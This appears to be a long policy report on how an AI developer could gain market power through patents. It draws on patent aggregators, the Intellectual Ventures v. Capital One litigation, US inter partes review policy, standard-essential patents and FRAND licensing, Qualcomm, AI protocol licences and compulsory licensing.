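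Intellectual Ventures is smaller now but still active. It is suing American Airlines over six patents, which it says cover in-flight Wi-Fi and widely used software such as Kubernetes and Docker. A Texas judge refused to narrow the case in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Airlines Loses Bid to Narrow Case Over Wi-Fi Patents* (2025), and the final pretrial conference is due in January 2027. The company is also suing Southwest Airlines, and it sold another group of patents in late 2025.

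Intellectual Ventures' tens of thousands of patents brought in billions of dollars, but there is no sign that they gave it control of any industry. It had little reason to seek control, since an aggregator earns nothing from a product that nobody sells. The comparison may also understate what a developer could do, because Intellectual Ventures mostly bought patents that others were willing to sell, while a developer could keep its models' best inventions. Ewing and Feldman note that mass aggregators generally stayed out of pharmaceuticals, where a single patent can be extremely valuable, so their record is poor evidence about a large portfolio of drug patents.

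### Why weak patents still give leverage

A company can't safely ignore a large portfolio even if nearly all of it is worthless. Suppose each of *n* patents has an independent chance *p* of being both valid and infringed. The chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one holds is

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If *p* is only 2%, the result rises quickly with the number of patents:

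| Patents | Chance that at least one holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

A low value of *p* is realistic for patents bought in bulk. Intellectual Ventures concedes in Fortune's *An audience with the king of the patent trolls* (2011) that the hit rate on inventions "is not high", because mainstream technology often goes in a different direction.

The formula assumes that the patents succeed or fail independently, but their fates are often linked. The *Alice* ruling, for example, weakened thousands of software patents at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court ruling invalidates all 100 patents, and that otherwise each independently has a 4% chance of holding. The average chance per patent is still 2%, but the chance that at least one holds drops from 87% to 49%.

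A developer's patents could easily share such a weakness. If one model produced all the inventions and staff followed the same routine each time, a ruling that the routine does not count as human conception would threaten the whole portfolio.

The formula also leaves out the cost of lawsuits. If the owner can sue over five patents at a time, it needs twenty lawsuits to test a hundred. At an assumed $3 million per lawsuit for each side, each would spend $60 million. The owner would expect two patents to hold, and would need $30 million from each to break even. An aggregator might well give up at that cost, but a developer might be willing to pay it to keep a rival out of a valuable market.

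### Capital One refuses to pay

Intellectual Ventures said it had about 3,500 patents on services that banks provide, and it offered banks a licence to its whole portfolio. Capital One alleged that the price was more than $100 million and that Intellectual Ventures wouldn't identify many of the patents. Capital One refused to pay, and Intellectual Ventures sued it in Virginia in 2013 and in Maryland in 2014, over ten patents in total. Intellectual Ventures dropped three of the patents and lost on the other seven.

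Those defeats are weaker evidence about the remaining patents than they seem. If one in five of the banking patents would have held up, and the company had chosen seven at random, it would still have lost all seven about 21% of the time. But it presumably chose some of its better ones, which makes the defeats stronger evidence against the rest than a random selection would.

Capital One also brought antitrust claims in both courts. The fullest account is the 2017 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Intellectual Ventures I LLC v. Capital One Financial Corp*. Capital One's expert, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, argued that Intellectual Ventures was engaged in hold-up, because the banks had already spent heavily on online banking and cash machines when it approached them. She also argued that Intellectual Ventures strengthened its position by accumulating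 patents, concealing them and suing repeatedly.

Richard Gilbert, a Berkeley economist, replied for Intellectual Ventures that its patents belonged to many separate technology markets, and that Capital One would have to show for each market that banks had no good substitute. He added that nobody could call the price excessive, because no bank had bought a licence and so no price existed.

Judge Paul Grimm thought a jury could reasonably side with Capital One on monopoly power. He thought checking thousands of patents for substitutes was almost impossible, and pointed out that Intellectual Ventures had lined up nine people with PhDs to support its claims about just four patents. But he ruled against Capital One on two other grounds. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine generally protects people from antitrust liability for going to court, unless the lawsuit is a sham, and the Virginia court had already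 rejected essentially the same claims.

The Virginia judge had objected that Capital One's proposed market amounted to whatever patents Intellectual Ventures happened to own. Capital One had also offered no evidence that the fees were above a competitive level. In *Intellectual Ventures I LLC v. Capital One Financial Corp* (2019), the Federal Circuit held that Capital One was bound by these findings. Capital One had dropped its appeal in Virginia, so no appeals court decided whether a huge portfolio of weak patents can be an unlawful monopoly.

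A developer might be more exposed to such a claim. The Virginia judge stressed that Intellectual Ventures didn't compete with Capital One, and a developer that sued a rival couldn't say the same. Noerr–Pennington would still protect its genuine lawsuits. Capital One's third claim relied on a law against acquiring assets in ways that reduce competition. That law can apply to buying patents, but it may not cover a company that files for its own.

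Hiding the scope of its large portfolio was an important part of the aggregator's leverage. Miller and Ordover (2015), in *Intellectual Ventures v. Capital One*, argue that this discourages companies from designing around individual patents, because they can't tell whether they would still infringe others. A developer that held patents in its own name would lose this advantage once the patent office published them.

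### Defensive aggregators

Companies that fear these demands can act together. John Amster left Intellectual Ventures and founded RPX in 2008. RPX buys patents that might otherwise end up in lawsuits and licenses them to its members. By 2011 it had about 65 members and had spent more than $300 million. Another firm, Unified Patents, uses technology companies' money to challenge patents at the patent office.

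RPX has sometimes bought patents, secured licences for its members and then resold the patents, which leaves the new owners free to sue everyone else. Members had to stay for three years before their licences became permanent.

Defensive patent aggregation would help a developer's rivals only a little. They could pool their money to challenge the developer's patents, as Unified Patents' backers do, but RPX's main method, buying patents, works only when the owner is willing to sell.

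### What happens to the companies they sue

The best evidence that aggregators do harm comes from *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019). It examines lawsuits filed from 2005 to 2015 against publicly traded American companies by "non-practising entities", which own patents but don't make products. A company with cash holdings one standard deviation larger was about twice as likely to be sued. Cash from an unrelated part of the business mattered almost as much as cash from the part accused of infringement. Large aggregators accounted for most of this pattern, and lawsuits by small inventors didn't show it. Manufacturers such as IBM and Intel didn't pick richer targets when they sued over patents.

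Companies that settled or lost then cut their research spending by roughly 20%, compared with similar companies. The comparison isn't an experiment, so companies that settled may already have been in a weaker position. But if the effect is real, a developer could slow its rivals' research without winning an injunction or even a trial.

James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated that these disputes cost accused American companies about $29 billion in 2011. Critics replied that much of this was settlements and licence fees, which move money between companies rather than destroy it. That defence is weaker if little of the money reaches inventors. Cohen and colleagues cite estimates by Bessen, Meurer and others that only a small fraction does, and they found no sign that it had made small inventors more innovative.

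Defenders see aggregators as useful middlemen that can find buyers and afford lawsuits when a lone inventor may not be able to. *The New Patent Intermediaries* (2013), by Andrei Hagiu and David Yoffie, points out that most patent sales are private deals with secret prices, and that middlemen can help in such an inefficient market. *The Patent Troll* (2019), by Abrams, Akcigit and colleagues, tested the idea on tens of thousands of patents that non-practising entities had held or traded, and found some support for both defenders and critics. Later innovation fell in fields where these firms had bought patents, but the paper's model implies that the firms encourage the original inventors. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how much infringement comes from producers that don't innovate themselves.

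The middleman defence mostly doesn't apply to an AI developer, because it would be enforcing its own inventions and could afford its own lawyers. The harm to targets could be much the same, though, so in this respect the evidence on aggregators may understate the net harm a developer would do.

### What limits enforcement

Before 2006, US courts almost automatically granted an injunction to a patent owner that won its case. The Supreme Court ended this in *eBay v. MercExchange*. To get an injunction, an owner must now show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that one wouldn't hurt the public interest.

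Owners that only license patents usually struggle with the first two, because they were already willing to accept money. Christopher Seaman, a law professor, found that between 2006 and 2013 courts granted 16% of contested requests for permanent injunctions from patent assertion entities and about 80% of those from everyone else.

*eBay* therefore restrains aggregators much more than it would restrain a developer. A developer that sells a product and loses customers to a rival's infringing version has a good argument that money isn't enough to compensate it. The rule would help rivals mainly in fields where the developer held patents but sold nothing, which could be most fields if its models invented very widely.

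Lawsuits are also slow, and taking a large US patent case through trial commonly costs each side several million dollars. A patent owner that waits too long to sue can lose its damages. In April 2026, a Texas judge erased a $175 million verdict against Verizon because the patent's owner had known of the infringement by early 2017 and didn't sue until July 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Avoids $175 Million Verdict Due to Patent Owner's Delay* (2026). Such rulings are unusual because the Supreme Court held in 2017 that delay alone generally can't bar damages from the six years before a suit. But a developer that ignored infringement while it was ahead, and sued only after losing its lead, might face the same argument.

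The third limit is inter partes review, in which the patent office reviews a patent it has already granted. Congress created the procedure in 2011 as a cheaper alternative to court. A challenger has to show only that a claim is more likely than not invalid, whereas a court requires clear and convincing evidence. But the challenger can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, so it can't argue that no human conceived the invention, which may be the biggest weakness in a developer's patents.

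### US policy since 2025

The patent office can refuse a request for review, and since 2025 it has accepted far fewer. Coke Morgan Stewart, then its acting director, began refusing requests by arguing that an older patent's owner had "settled expectations" that nobody would challenge it. Morgan Lewis' *First Institutions Under Squires* (2025) traces this doctrine to *iRhythm v. Welch Allyn*. In October 2025 the new director, John Squires, began deciding himself whether to start each review, which the office's judges had done before. The share of requests accepted fell from 68% in fiscal year 2024 to 42% in the part of fiscal year 2026 that Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* covers.

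Courts have so far declined to interfere. In November and December 2025, the Federal Circuit rejected several companies' challenges to the refusals, including four over patents that had been in force for at least nine years, according to Daily Journal's *New PTO rules curtail inter partes review, alter patent litigation balance*. In February 2026, it also upheld earlier instructions on refusing reviews, which companies including Cisco, Intel and Google had challenged. Those companies then prepared to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

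The office has since become somewhat less strict. Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, report that it refused about 60% of requests on discretionary grounds in June 2025 but only 15% in September 2026. They say that challengers have adapted to the new policy, so the rate may have fallen partly because companies no longer file requests they expect to lose. Since 16 November, panels of judges have again decided whether a challenge is strong enough, but only after Squires has had the chance to refuse it for other reasons.

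A proposed rule would make some of the restrictions more durable. It would limit reviews of patents that have already survived a challenge, and reviews that run alongside a lawsuit. The patent office received more than 11,000 comments, and by mid-2026 the rule had reached its final White House review, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*.

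"Settled expectations" would be particularly useful for lock-in. If a developer filed for a patent in 2027 and received it in 2029, the patent would be nine years old in 2038, with nine years left. Rivals could challenge it early, but they would have to guess which of thousands of patents would matter a decade later. By the time they knew, the office might refuse their challenge as too late, and they would have to go to court.

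The office argues that its policy helps small companies. In *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), C4IP, a group that campaigns for stronger patents, quotes the office's view that "weakened patent rights can contribute to market concentration in innovative industries". A large company that can copy a small rival's invention and then wear it down with repeated challenges will usually win on its other advantages. This is a fair point when the small company owns the patent, but the policy also protects large companies that own patents, because the doctrine of settled expectations applies regardless of who the owner is.

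The government has also become more supportive of injunctions. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office told a Texas court, in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, that a patent owner may suffer irreparable harm even if it makes no products, because the value of a patent can be hard to calculate.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The RESTORE Patent Rights Act would presume that a patent owner who proves infringement should get an injunction, and leave the infringer to argue otherwise. The PREVAIL Act would generally limit requests for inter partes review to companies that a patent owner had sued or threatened, and would make them prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. Members of both parties reintroduced the bills in 2025. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends.

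### Suing the developer back

Unlike an aggregator, an AI developer sells products, so the companies it sues can countersue over them. Even a company with no suitable patents can buy some. When the video-recorder company TiVo sued Verizon in 2009, Verizon bought a patent from one of Intellectual Ventures' shell companies and used it to countersue. Vlingo, a small speech-recognition company, bought seven patents for its fight with the much larger Nuance.

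A developer could try to escape this by moving its patents to a separate company, as others have done. In 2009 the chipmaker Micron transferred about 3,400 US patents, roughly a fifth of its total, to Round Rock Research, a new firm that made no products. VLSI, a company created by the investment firm Fortress, acquired patents that had belonged to the Dutch chipmaker NXP. In 2021 a jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI $2.2 billion. The patent office later cancelled one of the patents, and in May 2026 VLSI asked an appeals court to restore it, according to Bloomberg Law's *VLSI Says 'Mob' Motive Erased Patent Behind Historic Verdict* (2026).

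A developer would have many firms to choose from as partners. Fortress gained control of more than 20,000 patents from technology companies when it bought the licensing company IPValue in May 2026 (ip fray, 2026). A developer could also copy the deal that Digimarc, a digital watermarking company, made with Intellectual Ventures in 2010. Digimarc licensed nearly all its patents exclusively to Intellectual Ventures in return for $36 million and 20% of the profits, but kept the right to use the inventions in its own business.

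Separation works only if the target can't or won't retaliate against the developer, for example because it doesn't know who controls the firm suing it. An owner can stay hidden for years, as Intellectual Ventures did behind its shell companies, but some judges now ask who controls such companies. In 2023 a federal judge in Delaware, Colm Connolly, referred three lawyers at the patent firm IP Edge to a disciplinary board after learning that friends and relatives of its employees owned the companies that were suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Monetizer IP Edge Rebrands Following Investigations*.

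The developer would also lose some of its power to exclude rivals if it moved its patents to a separate company. Under *eBay*, a company that sold nothing would probably get damages but no injunction, so rivals could stay in the market if they paid. Keeping the patents would make an injunction more likely but expose the developer to countersuits. The RESTORE Act would largely remove this trade-off, because a company that sold nothing would start with the same presumption in favour of an injunction as a company that sold products.

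## What do standard-essential patents show about technology nobody can avoid?

A standard-essential patent (SEP) covers technology that anyone following a technical standard has to use, whereas most companies could do without the patents that Intellectual Ventures collected. A company whose phones connect to 5G networks, for example, has to use the methods in the 5G standard, so it needs rights to the patents that cover them. An AI developer with even a few patents like these would have a lot of bargaining power.

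### How a patent becomes essential

Engineers from competing companies write telecoms standards together at bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). For each technical problem they compare proposals and choose one. If a company has a patent on the winning proposal, everyone who builds to the standard needs a licence.

A company that tells ETSI its patent is essential also undertakes to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. These are broadly the terms a willing owner and a willing user would agree on, which leaves a lot of room to dispute the price. English courts treat the undertaking as a contract that users can enforce. Under ETSI's rules, it also binds anyone who later buys the patent, so an owner can't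 escape it by moving its patents to a separate company.

An owner that makes this promise gives up most of its power to exclude rivals. In return, it can collect royalties on every product that follows the standard.

### Hold-up and hold-out

Suppose a standards body is choosing between a patented method and a free one, and the patented method makes each device worth $1 more. Before the choice, no manufacturer would pay more than $1 per device for it. Once the standard uses the patented method, a manufacturer would have to redesign its chips to switch, and its devices might not work with anyone else's. Say this would cost it $6 per device.

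| Per device | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Value over the free method | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of switching | $0.00 | $6.00 |
| Most the manufacturer would pay | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| Royalty if the two sides split the gain | $0.50 | $3.50 |

On 100 million devices, the owner would collect $350 million instead of $50 million for an invention that is no better than before. The extra $300 million is hold-up. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro's 2007 paper on hold-up shows that the threat of an injunction can produce such an overcharge even when the patent is weak and covers a minor feature. A FRAND promise is meant to keep the royalty near what the two sides would have agreed to before adoption.

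Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, that users hold out by refusing to pay until a court makes them. Suppose a fair licence costs $100 million. A manufacturer that refuses to pay spends $5 million on lawyers and has a 60% chance of eventually being ordered to pay the same $100 million. Refusing costs it $65 million on average, so it has no financial reason to agree. An injunction would change this calculation, but injunctions also make hold-up possible.

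### Qualcomm

Qualcomm, an American company that pioneered the radio technology behind 3G, owns many essential patents and sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. It refused to sell chips to phone makers that hadn't licensed its patents, a policy known as "no licence, no chips". Its usual royalty was 5% of a phone's wholesale price.

Qualcomm also declined to license rival chipmakers. Under a doctrine called patent exhaustion, a patent owner can't charge again for a product once someone has sold it with the owner's permission. If Qualcomm had licensed a chipmaker, it could have collected a royalty only on the chip, which costs far less than the phone.

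The FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017, and Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019. Koh found that phone makers had accepted unreasonably high royalties, owed even on phones with a rival's chip, because they feared losing their chip supply. If a fair royalty was $5 and Qualcomm got $8, for example, the extra $3 made every rival chip more expensive to use. Qualcomm's own chips carried the same $3, but Qualcomm received the money and could afford to cut its chip prices. Koh ordered Qualcomm to license rival chipmakers and renegotiate with its customers.

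A federal appeals court unanimously reversed the decision in August 2020. It held that companies generally have no antitrust duty to help their rivals, and that Qualcomm's royalties did not distort competition in chips because phone makers owed the same royalties whichever company's chips they used. Phone makers might have paid too much, but they were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors, and the court thought that contract and patent law should deal with any broken FRAND promise. It also found that Qualcomm's exclusive deals with Apple had not substantially shut out other chipmakers.

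The court's point about equal royalties is the least convincing, because a royalty paid to one competitor doesn't affect all competitors equally. Shapiro, who testified for the FTC, made this argument at trial. Other governments were stricter. China fined Qualcomm $975 million in 2015, and South Korea's highest court upheld a fine of more than $800 million in 2023. The European Commission also fined Qualcomm for its payments to Apple, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision.

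Qualcomm is probably the best example of patent income that outlasts a customer's need for the company's products. Apple began using its own modem in 2025, but its licence from Qualcomm runs until at least March 2027. Qualcomm's licensing business had revenue of about $5.6 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. To keep that income, Qualcomm had to keep inventing, because older patents expired and each generation of mobile technology brought a new standard. It also never used its patents to drive phone makers, who pay it royalties, out of the market.

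### Injunctions and worldwide rates

In *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice set out how the owner of an essential patent and a user should negotiate:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer and explains how it calculated the royalty.
4. The user accepts or promptly makes a FRAND counter-offer.
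5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for the royalties while the dispute continues.

A dominant owner that seeks an injunction without doing its part may be breaking competition law. A user that stalls can lose this protection.

In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), a case over patents Unwired Planet had bought from Ericsson, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that British courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence. A user that infringes a valid British patent and refuses such a licence may have to stop selling in Britain. In 2022 the Court of Appeal went further and held that manufacturers must agree in advance to pay whatever rate the court sets or face an injunction, according to Managing IP's *Court of Appeal upholds landmark Apple v Optis ruling*. One patent in a medium-sized market can therefore lead to payments for a worldwide portfolio. In a companion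 case to *Unwired Planet*, Britain accounted for only about 1% of Huawei's sales.

Courts have struggled to determine FRAND rates. In 2023, the High Court decided that Apple owed the patent holder Optis $56.43 million plus interest. The Court of Appeal raised this to $502 million in 2025, or $0.15 per device. On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the larger award and sent the case back to the High Court, as Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal had relied too much on a licence between Optis and Google, and that owners aren't entitled to the top of a range of FRAND rates. It also held that courts setting FRAND terms shouldn't disregard the usual six-year limit on bringing claims. Applying that limit may reward users for delay. Optis sued in 2019 over a licence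 period that ends in 2027, so the licence could be close to expiring before the courts settle its price.

Courts in different countries can also price the same licence differently. In spring 2026, England's High Court decided that Samsung owed the Chinese company ZTE $392 million, while the Munich Regional Court decided on $640 million, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026). The English judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence with Apple. The Munich court assumed that all cellular patents together should cost 8% of a $170 device, or $13.60, and gave ZTE 5.7% of that before making adjustments. WilmerHale says the court cited no evidence for the 8%. A court in Chongqing set a third rate within days of the other two.

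### What governments have done

In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to make SEP licensing more predictable. It included a register of SEPs, checks on whether they were really essential, expert opinions on total royalties, and a conciliation procedure to help the parties agree on FRAND terms without going to court. The European Parliament backed the plan in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83, with 78 abstentions. The Commission then announced it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*.

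The European Parliament has sued the European Commission, arguing that the Commission ended the legislative process for the regulation on standard-essential patents without proper grounds and never clearly explained why (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026). According to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026), a judgment is not expected before 2027. Even if Parliament wins, the member states would have to agree on the regulation.

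Britain has also decided against major changes. According to C4IP (2026), its government in October 2026 rejected limits on injunctions, compulsory disclosure of patents and an official service for checking whether patents are essential to a standard. The government may still give courts a larger role in setting licensing rates early, and may offer its own opinions on those rates.

In the United States, the Justice Department now worries more about hold-out than hold-up. It told a court in April 2026 that breaking a promise to license on reasonable terms is not in itself exclusionary (IPWatchdog, *DOJ Again Pushes Back Against Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The Justice Department and the patent office also want the International Trade Commission to ban imports that infringe standard-essential patents except in "truly extraordinary circumstances" (Alston & Bird, 2026). These bans matter because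 the *eBay* rule, which makes it harder to get an injunction from a court, doesn't apply to them.

This is current government policy, not settled law, and it could change again. RPX's *Patent’s Inclusion in a Standard Does Not Automatically Convey Market Power* (2026) describes a 2013 statement that focused on hold-up and a 2019 replacement that favoured injunctions. The Biden administration withdrew the replacement in 2022.

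### Have owners of essential patents overcharged?

Patent owners sometimes ask for far more than a court will award. Motorola wanted 2.25% of the price of Microsoft products that used its Wi-Fi and video compression patents, which Microsoft estimated would cost it $4 billion a year. In 2013 a federal judge set the FRAND royalty at about $1.8 million a year. Opening demands are often unrealistic, so this gap doesn't show what users typically pay. But the English judge in *Samsung v ZTE* thought the threat of injunctions had probably raised the prices in Samsung's signed licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital.

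C4IP reports that the British government found that complaints about injunction threats were largely anecdotal and that injunctions which disrupted the market were rare. But the rarity of these injunctions is only weak evidence that threats have little effect, because if a threat works, the user pays and the owner never needs the injunction.

In a 2015 study, Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine looked for signs of hold-up in product prices instead. They found that quality-adjusted prices of products that depend heavily on SEPs, such as phones, fell faster than those of almost any other kind of product. They also found no sign that prices fell faster after *eBay* weakened the threat of injunctions. If hold-up were severe, they argued, these industries should have stagnated.

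Critics, including Lemley and Shapiro, reply that prices might have fallen even further without hold-up. If better technology cuts the cost of a phone from $200 to $100 and hold-up adds 5% throughout, the price falls from $210 to $105, the same 50% drop as without hold-up. The study is good evidence that hold-up hasn't crippled the phone industry, but it doesn't rule out a steady overcharge.

Estimates of the total royalties phone makers pay vary widely. In 2014 Ann Armstrong of Intel and the lawyers Joseph Mueller and Timothy Syrett added up royalties of more than $120 on a $400 smartphone. Galetovic, Haber and Lew Zaretzki later estimated that phone makers had paid 3.4% of the value of phones sold in 2016. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) puts the total at about $40 per device for 4G alone, based on what the Court of Appeal awarded Optis.

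| Estimate | Total royalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett | Over $120 on a $400 phone | Largely owners' public asking prices |
| Linklaters | About $40 per device, 4G only | Extending the overturned award to all owners |
| Munich Regional Court | $13.60 on a $170 device | Assumed 8% for cellular patents |
| Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki | 3.4% of phone sales in 2016 | Licensing revenue |

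The highest estimate overstates what phone makers pay, because they negotiate discounts and trade licences. The lowest leaves out the value of the patents they license in return. The true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, since most phone makers would have found a 30% royalty very hard to survive. But a company with no patents to trade may pay more than the average.

Many patents that owners declare essential are not. In a 2005 study of 3G, David Goodman and Robert Myers judged only about a fifth to be essential. The International Center for Law & Economics' *UK IPO SEP Consultation 2025* gives a more recent estimate of 25–40%. ETSI doesn't check declarations, and companies often make them before the standard or the patent's claims are final. Lemley and the economist Timothy Simcoe found that SEPs in US lawsuits were more likely than comparable patents to survive a validity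 challenge, but less likely to be found infringed. But courts found that six of the seven patents Optis asserted were essential and infringed, though Optis had presumably chosen strong ones.

### Writing patents to match a standard

An AI developer could try to gain essential patents by tracking a standard as others write it. In the United States, an applicant can keep filing new versions of an application, called continuations, and rewrite the claims to cover what the standards committee has chosen. The new patent keeps the original filing date, but the original application must already describe the idea.

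Companies already try to make their patents essential to standards. Byeongwoo Kang and Rudi Bekkers found that companies in mobile telecommunications filed many patents just before standards meetings, then sent the inventors to argue for including the technology. Other patents cited these "just-in-time" patents less often, which suggests that they had less technical merit. Florian Berger, Knut Blind and Nikolaus Thumm found that European applications for patents declared standard-essential had more claims and more amendments than similar applications, which is what one would expect if applicants were adjusting them to fit the standard.

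A model could do much of this work automatically by reading each new draft of a standard, comparing it with thousands of pending applications, and proposing claims that match. It could also write the original applications to describe hundreds of designs that a committee might later choose. The patent office adds a $2,700 surcharge for a continuation filed more than six years after the first application, but that is far less than a royalty on every phone would bring in.

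The reward depends partly on how courts divide royalties. Suppose a developer owns 100 of a standard's 2,000 essential patents. If a court divided the Munich court's $13.60 by counting patents, the developer would get $0.68 per device. With 400 more essential patents, it would own 500 of 2,400 and get $2.83, mostly at the expense of the other owners. Courts can correct for this. WilmerHale reports that the Munich court now thinks it should have cut the value of ZTE's portfolio by 15%, because Chinese state incentives encourage companies to file patents. The court could make a similar deduction for patents that a model had made very cheap to file.

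The developer might also be able to avoid making a FRAND promise. The memory company Rambus attended meetings of a standards body while pursuing patents on technology the body was adopting. The FTC ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived the other members, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2008. The court held that the FTC hadn't shown that the body would have chosen a different technology if it had known about the patents. Under that decision, deceiving a standards body merely to avoid a FRAND promise was not enough to prove unlawful monopolisation.

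A developer that stays out of a standards body makes no licensing promise that it could break, but it also has less chance to steer the standard towards its own patents. A developer that takes part has to persuade engineers from rival companies, who know what patents are worth. The designers of 6G plan to use AI in the radio link itself, but companies such as Qualcomm, Huawei and Ericsson have much more experience of negotiating standards than the leading AI developers.

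### Patents on AI protocols

AI developers have so far given away their most widely used protocols. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets AI agents work together.

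Both protocols use the Apache 2.0 licence, although older contributions to MCP came under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents. Under Apache 2.0, every contributor grants a free licence to any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. This is more generous than FRAND, which allows the patent owner to charge. A user that sues someone for patent infringement over the software loses the patent licences it received.

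The licence still leaves gaps. It doesn't bind companies that never contributed, so an outsider could patent something that every user of MCP needs. It covers only the contributed work and versions derived from it, so a company that writes its own software from the published specification might not be clearly protected. A developer could also patent a much better way of using the protocol, as long as the protocol didn't require it.

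Other standards bodies have different rules. The World Wide Web Consortium generally requires free licences for web standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force asks participants to disclose relevant patents, but doesn't make them promise any particular licensing terms.

AI should also make hold-up over software protocols less profitable, because a coding agent can rewrite a program for a new protocol much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a chip. Faster rewriting would reduce the $6 switching cost in the earlier example, but it wouldn't remove the part that comes from losing contact with everyone who still uses the old protocol.

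### Unavoidable technology with no FRAND promise

A technology can become unavoidable without a standards body adopting it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017, and Google received a US patent on it in 2019. No FRAND promise appears to cover this patent, which should last until about 2038. Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over it, and might not win if it did, because the patent claims a system with an encoder, which many language models leave out. Google has related patents with different claims, but a court might find those ineligible under *Alice*.

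The transformer probably became so common partly because Google published it and let others build on it. If Google had demanded royalties in 2018, researchers would have had more reason to develop an alternative. A developer could therefore leave an invention open until everyone relied on it and then enforce the patent, though a court might hold the delay against the developer.

The law is less developed where the patent owner never made a FRAND promise. In a 2009 case over a Philips patent needed to make recordable CDs, Germany's highest civil court held that a manufacturer could resist an injunction if it had made an unconditional offer for a licence that the owner couldn't reasonably refuse, and was already acting as if it had one. American law offers users less protection. But according to RPX, the Justice Department assesses market power by considering whether there are alternatives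 to the standard and whether the owner has made commitments that limit its power. A developer with an unavoidable patent and no FRAND promise would appear to have market power on both counts.

How long rivals need a patented technology depends on why they can't avoid it. Phones must use the same 5G methods as the network, so a rival that invents a better method still can't switch to it alone. But drug companies can make proteins in different ways, so rivals would need a patented process only until they found one nearly as good.

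The most worrying case would be an interface that everyone had to match but one company controlled. The format that programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models comes fairly close. Google and many smaller providers accept requests in the same format so that customers can switch to them easily. OpenAI doesn't appear to have a patent that would stop them. If it obtained one, its pledge to use its patents "defensively" would be the only public promise limiting how it used that patent, and the pledge includes no terms on licences or their price.

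## What could governments and courts do about a developer's patent monopoly?

Every patent depends on the state that granted it for enforcement. If a rival ignored OpenAI's US patent on a battery additive, OpenAI could only ask an American court or agency to enforce it, under laws that Congress can change. A government can therefore break a patent monopoly without interfering with the developer's models or data centres.

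TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, restricts how far governments can limit patents. Member countries must offer patents in all fields of technology, let them last at least twenty years from filing, and enforce them. But TRIPS also allows governments to override a patent in some circumstances.

### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets someone use an invention without the patent owner's consent. Article 31 of TRIPS doesn't restrict a government's reasons for granting one, but it sets conditions:

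- The government must consider each case "on its individual merits".
- The applicant must first have tried to agree reasonable terms with the owner, except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.
- The licence must be non-exclusive and mainly serve the domestic market.
- The owner must receive "adequate remuneration" and be able to seek an independent review.

If a court or agency has found that the owner behaved anti-competitively, the government can skip the negotiation, allow unlimited exports and take the abuse into account when it sets the payment. A developer's chip patents would be harder to override than its drug patents, because TRIPS allows governments to license semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct.

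Colombia used this power in 2024 on dolutegravir, an HIV drug from ViiV Healthcare. It was the country's first compulsory licence for a medicine, according to the medical charity MSF (2026). ViiV's version had cost about $1,224 per patient per year, and the licence let the health ministry buy a generic for $44 (Third World Resurgence). But the process was slow. The ministry declared a public interest in October 2023, issued the licence in April 2024, and received the first generic tablets in February 2025 (Raja, *In major win, a key HIV drug arrives in Colombia*, 2025). ViiV and its partner Shionogi argued before a regional court that the licence lacked a proper end date. The court dismissed their case on 27 April 2026, one day before the licence's latest possible expiry date (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Andean Court upholds Colombia's compulsory license for HIV treatment*, 2026).

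A government would struggle to open up 10,000 patents in this way, because it has to consider each case separately. But it would rarely need to open up that many, since restoring competition in one product only requires licensing the patents that cover that product.

A licence also doesn't include the knowledge needed to make the product. Generic manufacturers already knew how to make dolutegravir, but a new AI-designed process might depend on details the developer had kept secret.

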